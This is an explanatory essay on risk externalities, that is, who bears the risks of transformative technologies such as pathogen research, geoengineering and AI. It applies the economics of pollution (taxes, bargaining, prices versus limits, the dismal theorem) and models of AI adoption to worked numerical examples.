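# Risk externalities: who bears the risk of transformative technologies

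## What a risk externality is

A risk externality is a chance of harm that one party's decision places on people who took no part in the decision and did not agree to it. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses creates one for everyone an escaped virus could reach. The idea combines the economics of external costs, which developed around pollution and similar nuisances, with the ethics of risk, a younger branch of philosophy concerned with when people may expose one another to danger.

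The concept of an externality comes from economics. Alfred Marshall wrote in the 1890s about effects of a business that reach beyond the business itself, and Arthur Pigou built a theory of social waste on the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Suppose a factory earns 1,000 dollars a day by running a furnace, and the soot costs the laundry next door 1,500 dollars a day in spoiled washing. The factory's owner runs the furnace because only the 1,000 dollars appears in his accounts, but together the two businesses lose 500 dollars a day. The laundry's 1,500 dollars is an external cost, or negative externality, meaning a cost of an activity that falls on people outside it rather than on those who carry it out. Internalising the cost means making the factory bear it, for example through the tax Pigou proposed.

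Suppose the factory has a worn boiler instead of a sooty furnace. Each year, the boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding and destroying the laundry. In nearly every year nothing happens and neither business records a loss, but the laundry is still worse off. An insurer would charge a premium every year to cover the risk, and without insurance somebody still has to bear it.

### The definition and its borders

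A risk externality exists where three conditions hold together:

- a decision raises the probability of some harm;
- the harm would fall on people outside the decision;
- those people have neither agreed to the exposure nor received payment for it.

"Risk" is a slippery word here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. In "risk externality" the word means a probability, and the external cost consists in the raised probability itself, whether or not the harm ever occurs. An example from the same entry shows why. A very heavy transport has to cross a bridge that, without reinforcement, has a 50% chance of collapsing. Nobody reinforces it, and it holds. On what philosophers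 call the actualist view, which judges a gamble by the outcome that in fact came about, the decision was right. Few people would accept that verdict, and few would accept that a laboratory with a bad drain imposed nothing on its neighbours during its lucky years. (Whether exposure that never turns into harm also wrongs those neighbours is a separate and harder matter.)

Whether a decision raises a probability depends on the baseline, and the natural baseline is the same world without the decision. This gets complicated when an activity lowers one danger but creates another. In 2012 several research groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) recounts that advocates expected the work to improve disease surveillance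 and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. Both may have been right. It seems best to count the protection as an external benefit and the danger as an external cost, because a single net figure would hide that different people may receive them. Such trade-offs are common enough that the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* connects the growth of its field with them, since science and technology overcome natural risks but create new ones.

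People usually count as outside a decision if they have no contract with whoever makes it. *Genetically Modified Organisms and Liability* (Hutton, 2004) treats genetically modified organisms as a source of negative externalities because many of the costs of an accident would fall on third parties who have no contract with the user. The same virus could kill a laboratory technician and a bus driver on another continent, but only the technician has a contract, and with it some chance to refuse the work or ask for more money.

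The definition includes both agreement and payment, which address different concerns. Economists focus on payment because once the factory pays for the danger, it has a reason to weigh that danger, whatever the laundry thinks of the arrangement. Many moral philosophers focus on agreement instead and would not regard payment as permission. An owner who pays everyone put at risk without asking them has therefore met the economist's objection, but perhaps not the philosopher's.

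Several similar cases fall outside the definition. A solo climber raises the probability of a death, but the death would be her own and she chose the climb. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says that any reasonably complete ethics of risk must distinguish risks people take themselves from risks others impose on them. It must also distinguish imposed risks that the exposed person accepts from those she does not. A calculation that includes only outcomes and their probabilities cannot make these distinctions.

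If a plant's smoke kills a steady number of people every year, the harm is already occurring and is an ordinary external cost. Each person who breathes the smoke still faces a risk, because nobody can tell in advance who will die, but the total number of deaths is predictable. In a risk externality proper, the total harm is itself uncertain and may well be zero.

Losses that reach others only through prices are also excluded. Electric light took customers from candle makers, some of whom must have been ruined. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and do not count it as a waste of resources, because buyers of light gain from lower prices what candle makers lose in sales. Such losses can still be severe. The exclusion also needs care in practice, because a price can pass a real loss from one person to another. After poorly maintained drainage at Pirbright in England led to an outbreak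 of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007, governments paid for the compulsory slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and, as Farquhar and colleagues note, consumers faced higher food prices. Those higher prices passed on to shoppers a real loss from slaughtered animals and closed farms.

### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

In the laundry case, one party chooses and gains while another is at risk. The procedure in Hansson's (2018) *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* starts from this division. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into three roles: the decider, who chooses the activity; the beneficiary, who gains from it; and the bearer, who is exposed to the harm. (Hansson's terms are decisionmaker, beneficiary and risk-exposed.) One person can hold more than one role, so there are seven possible combinations for anyone the decision affects. The analyst looks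 for combinations that are ethically problematic, and only then weighs the risks and benefits for each individual and analyzes how they are distributed.

The sorting keeps information that a simple sum loses. Simple cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses over everybody, and Wolff (2021), in *Risk and the Regulation of New Technologies*, objects that it therefore ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. This omission matters for economic as well as moral reasons. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, according to economic theory, deciders who do not bear the risk of an activity will take more of it than is best for society.

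| Activity | Decider | Beneficiary | Bearer | Risk externality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | The climber | The climber | The climber, sometimes a rescuer | No, apart from the danger to rescuers |
| Driver | The driver | The driver and passengers | The driver, other road users, pedestrians | Yes, but largely mutual |
| Nuclear plant | The operator and the licensing state | The operator and its electricity customers | Workers, neighbours, people downwind, sometimes in other countries | Yes, less whatever insurance would pay |
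| Pandemic-pathogen laboratory | Researchers, their institution, their funder | Researchers, and the public if the work yields vaccines | Laboratory workers and the public in any country | Yes |
| AI developer | The company and its investors | The company, its investors, its users | Potentially anyone, users or not, including the company's own staff | Yes, of disputed size |

Drivers endanger one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that this reciprocity could help make such a risk acceptable, because each driver who is exposed to it may also expose others. This reasoning works less well for a pedestrian who never drives. For the nuclear plant, unlike the other cases, the overlap between roles depends on where people live. The people nearest to the reactor often use its electricity, while a downwind population across a border may get none.

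The gap between private and public interest in the AI developer's row is more an assumption than a measurement. In *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice partly on the premises that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest and that the risks are poorly understood. They add that a different approach might be preferable if someone contests these premises. The row therefore shows who would bear a risk if there is one, but not how large that risk would be.

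Pathogen research and AI also differ from the boiler in reach. A transformative technology changes production and daily life across most of society, as electricity did. Its benefits spread widely, so most people who bear its risks also benefit from it. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, report that average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in 150 years, much of it because of technology, and that life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80 years. These figures already include the harm from every boiler explosion and railway crash, and the balance is still strongly positive.

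The good record of past technologies does not include catastrophes that have yet to happen. Beckstead and Ord make an exception to that record for risks that could threaten large parts of the globe or human survival. They see engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and geoengineering (deliberately altering the Earth's climate or other planet-wide systems) as possible sources of such risks. In this report, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, and an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.

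Geoengineering is an extreme case for the three roles. In a case study that accompanies Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss proposals to cool the planet by pumping sulphate aerosols into the high atmosphere. The technique affects the whole Earth, so nobody can test it on one country alone, and its long-term consequences are poorly understood. Yet a single nation, or even a wealthy individual, could in principle decide to use it. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that "powerful technologies put more power into fewer hands". One decider could then impose the risk on 8 billion bearers who had no say, though many of them might benefit from a cooler climate.

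### A plant and a laboratory

Two imaginary businesses, with numbers made up for easy arithmetic, show what is unusual about risks of this kind. One is a plant whose smoke kills 100 people a year. The other is a laboratory that works with a pathogen and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million people. Each business earns its owner $50 million a year.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The usage is fairly recent: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced "risk" in this sense into risk analysis, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct meaning. For the laboratory the multiplication gives

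10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 deaths a year,

which is the plant's toll exactly. Suppose further that both exposures spread evenly over a world population of 8 billion. Each person's yearly risk of death is then 100 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80 million, from either source. Real smoke does not behave like this. If it stayed over a town of one million people, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 10,000. The even spread is there to remove such differences, so that nobody can object to one business on the ground that it singles out its neighbours.

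Economists compare these deaths with the owner's 50 million dollars by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and would each pay 100 dollars to eliminate it, then eliminating the risk for all of them avoids one expected death. Together they would pay 10 million dollars, so that is the value of a statistical life in this group. The figure reflects only what they would pay to reduce small risks. Nobody in the group has put a price on her own certain death or a named person's, and most would refuse to.

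At 10 million dollars per statistical life, 100 expected deaths a year give each business an annual external cost of 1 billion dollars, or 12.5 cents for each of 8 billion people. This is twenty times the owner's gain, so on these figures neither business is worth running unless it has large benefits for others that the example leaves out. Using a single value for the whole world is a simplification. What people would pay to reduce their risk of death depends on what they have, so a value based on poor people's payments would be lower. The example uses one value for everyone in order to count all deaths equally.

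The laboratory's owner also bears some of the risk, since the pathogen could kill her too. But her share is worth only 12.5 cents a year at the same valuation, against 50 million dollars of income. If she is purely self-interested, this gives her almost no reason to be careful, whereas a climber has good reason because all of the danger is hers. Similarly, the makers of a dangerous technology may well endanger themselves if the gain is private and the danger is divided among everyone alive.

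All the figures given so far are the same for the plant and the laboratory, but the laboratory's risk is correlated, meaning that it strikes many people together or none of them. Engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three failing would be one in a billion. But a single fire or maintenance mistake can damage all three, so that figure can't be relied on.

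If deaths from the plant's smoke are independent of one another, the yearly toll stays close to 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about 10, and falls between 70 and 130 in nearly every year. The laboratory's average toll is the same, but because its deaths are correlated, its standard deviation is about 31,600. If a stranger has died of the plant's smoke, the chance that any particular other person has also died of it that year is still about 1 in 80 million, compared with about 1 in 800 if a stranger has died in the laboratory's accident.

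Over a century, the plant kills about 10,000 people. The laboratory will most probably kill nobody, because its chance of an accident in that time is about 1 in 1,000. Across a thousand such laboratories, we would expect one accident per century. It would kill 10 million people, an average of 10,000 per laboratory.

No one would know the laboratory's probability so exactly. Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. The clear cases of known probability are textbook devices such as fair dice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, though the failure rate of a long-used machine part comes close to being known. For a pathogen laboratory, Farquhar and colleagues explain that analysts can break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each from past accidents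 and models of disease spread, but the records are incomplete and nobody can test some of the crucial quantities. For AI, the estimates have often been opinions. Beckstead and Ord cite a 2012 survey in which the median of 29 AI researchers gave an 8% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome for humanity. They warn against taking this figure at face value because the respondents were experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society, and most of the researchers contacted never replied.

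Experience corrects such estimates slowly when accidents are rare. A laboratory a hundred times as dangerous as the imaginary one, with a yearly accident probability of 1 in 1,000, would still have a 95% chance of going fifty years without an accident, and its staff would probably regard it as safe. Only a very long record helps, such as the one Beckstead and Ord use to bound the risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if that risk had been more than 1 in 500 per century, they would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving to the present. No new technology has a record that long, and an existential catastrophe would leave no one to learn from the error.

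People who accept all the probabilities can still disagree about whether the plant or the laboratory is worse. Someone who wants to save lives may find the plant worse, since closing it spares 100 people every year while closing the laboratory will almost certainly spare no one. Others find the laboratory worse because 10 million simultaneous deaths could break hospitals, governments and food supplies in a way that 100 scattered deaths do not. Part of this objection is that the calculation counted only deaths, which could be fixed by including the further damage. But some people would still mind the disaster more after every consequence was counted. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty die. The first option has twice the expected deaths, but a cautious person might still choose it to avoid the larger accident.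 Maximising expected utility, which ranks options by their probability-weighted value, rules out that choice if all deaths count equally and simply add up.

The economics is also unsettled. A government can bill the plant's owner every year for deaths that have occurred. The laboratory's owner would owe nothing, possibly for thousands of years, and then, at the same valuation, would owe 100 trillion dollars, which is two million years of her income. It is therefore unclear whether two activities with equal expected harm should be treated alike, either in what their owners pay or in what their owners are allowed to do to other people.

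## Applying the economics of pollution to catastrophic risk

Economists have developed remedies for pollution, including taxes, bargaining and limits on quantity. The imaginary plant and laboratory are convenient for testing each one, because they differ only in how the deaths occur.

### Taxing the risk

At 10 million dollars per statistical life, the owners of the plant and the laboratory would each owe a Pigouvian tax of 1 billion dollars a year. Each earns only 50 million, so both would close without being ordered to. An owner whose business was worth more than 1 billion dollars a year would pay the tax and keep operating, which would be the right result on these figures.

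Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, say the tax should equal the marginal net damage, the damage done by one more unit of the activity. They add that a reasonable money estimate of this damage is usually hard to obtain. For the plant, the hard part is valuing the deaths, since health statistics give a rough count of them. For the laboratory, the authority also needs the probability of an accident. The tax exceeds the owner's income, and the laboratory closes, as long as the authority puts the yearly probability above 1 in 2 million, which is a twentieth of the true figure. But estimates for accidents that have never happened can easily be off by more than a factor of 20. An authority that estimated 1 in 10 million would charge 10 million dollars, and the laboratory would stay open.

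With ordinary pollution, an authority can get around this problem by choosing a tolerable level of pollution and adjusting the tax by trial and error until firms meet it. For example, it could raise the plant's tax until deaths fell from 100 a year to 20. This method doesn't work for the laboratory, because the yearly number of deaths is almost certainly zero at every tax rate.

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) argues that a corrective tax can work in principle even when the harm is uncertain. In its model, a firm spends *x* on control, which results in a level *e* of the externality. If the state charges the expected harm at that level, *h(e)*, the firm chooses its spending to minimise *x + h(e)*. A benevolent dictator who knew the firm's costs would minimise the same sum. Because the firm knows its own control costs, the state gets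 the best available result without having to know them.

This proof assumes that the state can observe *e*. For the laboratory, *e* is the probability of an accident, which can't be measured directly. A real tax would have to be based on something observable, such as the number of experiments or the type of containment. The owner would then have a reason to improve whatever the state measures, and less reason to improve things like staff training or night-shift morale, which may matter just as much.

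### Bargaining

Ronald Coase disputed Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping the soot that harms a laundry would harm the factory that emits it, and that the aim should be to avoid the larger loss. If the law clearly defines both parties' rights and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient result themselves.

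The furnace from the earlier example earns the factory 1,000 dollars a day and costs the laundry 1,500. If the factory has the right to make soot, the laundry can offer it 1,200 dollars a day to stop, and both are better off. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory can offer at most 1,000 dollars to keep running, and the laundry refuses. The furnace shuts down either way, and the law only determines whether the laundry has to pay for it. Coase recognized that real bargaining has costs, and much of his article is about what courts and governments should do when those costs are high.

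Suppose the laboratory has the right to operate. Its owner would close it for a little over 50 million dollars a year, or about 0.625 cents from each of 8 billion people. Each person would gain 12.5 cents, about twenty times the contribution. Even so, the bargain would almost certainly fail. No single contribution decides whether the laboratory closes, so each person does best by letting the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Dealing with so many people is also expensive. The joint gain from closure is 950 million dollars a year, or just under 12 cents per person, so a scheme that costs 12 cents per person to run would use up all of it. And if the scheme succeeded, other people would have a reason to open dangerous laboratories to be paid for closing them.

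If the plant's smoke spread evenly over the world, the plant would be just as hard to buy out. If the smoke stayed over a town of one million people, each resident would pay 50 dollars for a closure worth 1,000 dollars a year to them, and a town council could collect the money. Coase's bargain therefore fails here because the harm is spread so widely, whether or not the deaths are correlated.

Giving the right to the people who bear the risk creates a different problem. Suppose the laboratory was worth $10 billion a year because of its vaccines. It could pay each of the world's 8 billion people 12.5 cents for the danger and still have $9 billion left. But it would need consent from all of them, and anyone who noticed this could demand a large part of the $9 billion for signing. Even if only one person in a billion held out, any one of those eight people could block a project that would leave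 everyone better off.

### Prices or limits

An authority can limit an activity instead of taxing it. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) begins with the case in which the authority knows everything. The best amount of clean air is the amount at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. In this case, the authority gets the same result whether it orders that amount or announces the matching price and lets firms find the amount themselves.

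The two methods produce different results when the authority is unsure of firms' costs. A price leaves the quantity uncertain, while a limit fixes the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, which would be a disaster. Ordering airlines and the military to supply planes would waste money but is clearly better.

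In Weitzman's formula, the advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² measures the authority's uncertainty about marginal cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit of clean air is worth less than the one before. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates the rule in words: a price is better when marginal benefit is flatter than marginal cost, and a limit is better when it is steeper. Steep damages favour limits because a small overshoot is then very harmful, and a price cannot rule one out.

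Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, points out that uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, which assumes that this uncertainty is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. So being unsure how bad a disaster would be is not in itself a reason to prefer a limit. The case for a limit depends on how quickly the expected damage grows as the regulated quantity increases.

In pathogen research, whether a charge or a limit works better depends on which quantity the authority regulates. Ten experiments carry about ten times the accident probability of one, so marginal harm is nearly flat in the number of experiments, which favours a charge. Harm rises much more steeply with transmissibility near the threshold where each infected person infects one other on average. In the simplest epidemic models, an outbreak starting from one case ends after about 10 cases if each person infects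 0.9 others, and after about 100 if each infects 0.99. At 1.1, it may infect more than a billion people. Because a slight error near the threshold can multiply the damage enormously, a limit on how transmissible a laboratory may make a virus seems much safer than a charge.

A rule can also be preferable for practical reasons. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Measuring how much pollutant seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has installed a given technology. Similarly, an inspector visiting a pathogen laboratory can check the air filters but can't measure the probability of an escape.

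Kaplow and Shavell think that economists have drawn too much from Weitzman's rule. The rule compares a limit with a single fixed tax rate, but a state could publish a schedule in which the rate rises with the harm, much as income tax rates rise with income. A good schedule can never do worse than a limit, because a limit is a schedule with a tax of zero up to some quantity and an infinite tax above it. Kaplow and Shavell also reject what they call the folklore that limits protect better against a large harm of unknown size. Weitzman had considered full schedules but set them aside as expensive to draw up and soon out of date.

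Kaplow and Shavell's logic seems right, but for a catastrophe the difference between a tax schedule and a limit mostly disappears. Near the epidemic threshold, the tax would have to jump from a modest sum to trillions of dollars. No firm could pay that, so firms would have to stay below the threshold, as they would under a limit. Kaplow and Shavell also acknowledge that when several firms contribute to one harm, each firm's correct tax rate depends on what the others do, and no firm learns its exact rate until all of them have reported. This uncertainty matters little for sulphur dioxide, because firms can correct a mistake in the next period, but it would matter a great deal if a mistake could cause a pandemic.

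### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The laboratory has so far had only one possible accident, which kills 10 million people. A worse pathogen might kill everyone. At the same valuation, the loss of 8 billion lives is 80 quadrillion dollars, so a yearly probability of only 1 in 80 million would add another billion dollars to the laboratory's tax. A probability of 1 in 8 million would add 10 billion. No accident record could distinguish these two figures, and yet the tax depends on which is correct. (The sum also leaves out everyone who would have lived later.)

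Weitzman made a more general argument of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the "dismal theorem". It concerns distributions with fat tails, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome becomes more extreme.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In one standard version, halving a society's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to it. Suppose a disaster might halve consumption once, twice, three times or more, and each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before. Each further halving then adds 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 times as much as the previous one to the expected value of an extra dollar after the disaster, so the sum is finite. But if each further halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as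 much as the previous one, and the sum is infinite.

Weitzman argued that ignorance alone can produce a tail fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. If people knew exactly how widely outcomes vary around their average, they could use a bell curve, whose tails are thin. But they must estimate that variation from limited data, and allowing for errors in the estimate fattens the tails. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would mean that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst case. Weitzman did not recommend that. He pointed out that any finite answer requires a cap on how bad the worst case can be, something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. He objected that the results of a cost-benefit analysis may then depend mainly on the cap and on guesses about the tail.

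William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar increases without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up nearly everything they have to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, but people do not behave that way, either privately or through their governments.

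This is a good reply to the claim that expected losses are infinite, but it is less helpful to an authority that has to set a tax. The laboratory's worst case would cost a finite 80 quadrillion dollars, yet the correct tax still varies by billions of dollars depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

### Safety as a global public good

Taxes and limits both need an authority that considers everyone who bears the risk, and for a pandemic no such authority exists. Suppose the laboratory is in a country of 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, whose share of the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. A government that fully counted the harm to its own citizens but ignored foreigners would set the tax at 10 million, and the laboratory would stay open because its income is 50 million. The same government would refuse to spend 15 million dollars a year on a containment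 system that removed the danger completely, even though the system would reduce the world's expected harm by 1 billion dollars a year.

A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Safety from pandemics is close to being a public good for the whole world. Countries undersupply it because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. A treaty could fix this, but a country that stays out still enjoys the safety that members provide. Large countries have somewhat better incentives. One with 1.4 billion people would set the tax at $175 million, which is enough to close the laboratory, although the owner might then move to a smaller country.

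Reducing emissions is so expensive that each country would like others to do it, but cooling the planet through geoengineering may be cheap enough for one country to do alone. The country that wants the most cooling can then provide it, and the others have to live with the result. Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015).

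Suppose three countries would prefer cooling of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, and that each country's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred level. If the third country acts, everyone gets 1.5 degrees, and the total loss is 2.25 + 1 + 0 = 3.25. The best common level is the average, about 0.67 degrees, which would reduce the total loss to about 1.17. This is a free-driver problem, which leads to too much of an activity, whereas a free-rider problem leads to too little. As a remedy, Weitzman proposed a vote in which more cooling requires a supermajority, and showed that in his model the right supermajority achieves the best common outcome.

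### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

The examples of the plant and the laboratory treat the technology as fixed and its risks as known. With a transformative technology, people learn about the danger while the technology spreads and improves. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this situation with artificial intelligence in mind and ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful.

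In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old, safe technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a "disaster" reveals it at some unknown date, and from then on every sector using the technology suffers damage each year in proportion to the technology's capability. Some sectors can switch back after the disaster, but others cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example of the latter, since it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after finding that they harm learning.

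People in the model learn by waiting. In the numerical example, there is a 20% probability of a flaw, and a flaw takes 20 years on average to show. Out of 100 such economies, 20 would have a flaw, and about 13 of those would suffer the disaster within the first 20 years. Of the remaining 87 economies, only about 7 would still have a hidden flaw. So after 20 years without a disaster, the probability of a flaw has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

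A planner who cares about everyone adopts the new technology in a sector when this year's gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. In a simplified notation, the condition is

N − O > p × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1)N/(r − G)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, G and g are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N. The left side is this year's extra output. On the right, p is the probability that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. It starts at 20% × 5% × 50% = 0.5%. The bracket is the cost of being stuck. The sector loses the old technology's output for good, and its damage exceeds its output every year from then on. Dividing by r − g or r − G converts a growing yearly amount into a present value.

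Adoption is gradual because p falls with each year without a disaster, while the gain on the left side of the condition grows. Sectors with less potential damage meet it earlier. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, but she still waits because she learns from waiting and may not be able to undo adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2%, and damages between one and five times output. The two technologies start out equally good. Working through the condition with these numbers gives the following share of sectors that should have adopted:

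| Years without a disaster | Probability of a hidden flaw | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, its damages also grow faster. Second, faster growth shrinks r − G, the discount rate minus the growth rate, which gives the distant future more weight. A net damage of one dollar a year has a present value of 71 dollars if it grows at 2.6%, but 500 dollars if it grows at 3.8%. Benefits far in the future also count for more, so a delay of a few years matters little by comparison.

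Acemoglu and Lensman show that this result applies only where the damage from a flawed technology exceeds its output. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The example is also sensitive to the discount rate, which is only just above the faster growth rate. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the same condition gives full adoption after about 32 years for the fast-growing technology and about 36 for the slow one, which reverses the order. The case for gradual adoption still holds at the higher rate, but the case for slowing down because a technology is improving quickly looks rather fragile.

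Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this if each sector's rate equals the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single rate is generally not enough. For example, hospitals might bear most of the damage from a flawed AI system through lawsuits, while a social media company might bear almost none of the damage from AI-generated disinformation. The company would then adopt before the hospitals, although the reverse order would be better for society. A uniform tax would delay both without changing their order. It can produce the best outcome only if the sectors where the technology could most harm society are also those where it could most harm the firms using it.

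Sector-specific taxes require a lot of information, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox". Sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, and the others must wait until a set date. In their model, there is always a sandbox that improves on no regulation, and combining one with a uniform tax is better still. They liken this approach to the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on high-risk uses.

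The "disaster" in this model is a yearly loss of output that society survives. Applying the model to an existential risk would go beyond its assumptions, since nobody would be left to switch back to the old technology.

### Waiting until harm appears

The case for delay also depends on the assumption that people will learn of the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) instead assumes learning by doing, where people can discover a harm only by using the technology and are more likely to discover it the more they use it.

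His model has two periods. Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 4 per period. (These numbers are illustrative and ignore discounting.) Over a single period, adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, society abandons it, and otherwise society gets another benefit of 1. The second period therefore has an expected value of 0.7, which brings the total to +0.5, so the information gained is worth the expected loss in the first period.

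The conclusion changes if society cannot abandon the technology. In this example, the best choice at a 30% probability of harm is then not to adopt it at all. At 20%, it is to adopt about two thirds of the way and go further only if no harm appears. So Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility calls for caution. They disagree about where the information comes from, which surely varies by harm. Researchers could hardly discover how chatbots affect teenagers' friendships without teenagers using them, but they can study a virus's transmissibility in animals. Learning by doing also assumes that society can withstand the harm that reveals the danger, which in the pathogen laboratory's case is the death of 10 million people.

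Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, then compares the instruments. Scientists in this second model can work on either of two rival technologies, each of which may prove harmful once people use it. Gans finds that liability, where adopters pay for harm after it occurs, does at least as well as a Pigouvian tax. The tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption, which does better than a ban on research. Part of the reason is that charges, unlike bans, leave open the possibility of improving a harmful technology, which may be worthwhile if a better version would bring benefits that outweigh the harm.

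The order of the first two depends on an assumption about what governments can do. In Gans's model, a tax on expected harm, imposed before the harm is proven, would achieve the best outcome, given a technical condition on how research produces results. Gans assumes that in practice a government can impose a tax only once harm is known. Liability then has an advantage because people anticipate it. An adopter who thinks there is a 10% chance of harm already factors in a tenth of the damages they would owe.

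This advantage is greatest for moderate harms. Gans notes that the case for a ban becomes stronger if a technology's harm would exceed its benefits even after further improvement. Liability also requires someone who can pay. In his model, liability does at least as well as the tax even when adopters cannot pay in full, but the harms he considers are at most twice the value of one step of technical progress. The laboratory's owner could pay almost none of the damages from an accident, so liability would do little to make her careful. Risks like hers have to be charged for or regulated before an accident happens.

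### Where climate change fits

The remedies work well for pollution because of features that catastrophic risks mostly lack. Climate change has some features of each.

| | Pollution | Catastrophic risk | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Authorities can measure emissions and count the harm | Nobody can observe the probability directly | Emissions are measurable, the worst outcomes are uncertain |
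| Feedback | Harm appears every year and corrects the estimates | Usually none before the disaster | Continuous but delayed by decades |
| Reversibility | Often good once the source stops | Poor, and none after extinction | Poor, since much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
| Correlation | Low, so yearly totals are steady | High, so nearly everyone is safe or very many are harmed | High worldwide, though damage varies by region |
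| Survivors to compensate | Most victims or their families | Possibly few or none | Many, though a large share are not yet born |

A government can tax carbon dioxide, like ordinary pollution, because it can work out emissions from fuel sales. Weitzman's rule also supports a tax. Damage depends on the total amount in the atmosphere, which has built up since the industrial revolution, so one year's emissions add very little to that total. If firms emit 10% more than expected in one year, the extra damage per tonne is almost the same as before, so the marginal benefit of cutting emissions is nearly flat. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimate that a price on greenhouse gases generates several times the expected net benefits of a limit on their quantity.

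The estimate is less reassuring if warming has thresholds. If an ice sheet begins to collapse irreversibly at some temperature, damage rises steeply around that point, and a limit on total emissions becomes more attractive. Nobody knows where such thresholds are, so the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus also matters here. An authority can also combine the two instruments. Kaplow and Shavell cite a 1976 result by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence that a mixture of a fixed-rate tax and quantity limits does better than either alone. A carbon tax could guide ordinary decisions, with a cap on total emissions in case the tax proved too low.

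Neither instrument settles who would impose it. Each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with the world, so countries cut too little. As warming continues, a country that suffers badly from it has a growing reason to cool the planet on its own, as a cheap alternative to cutting emissions.

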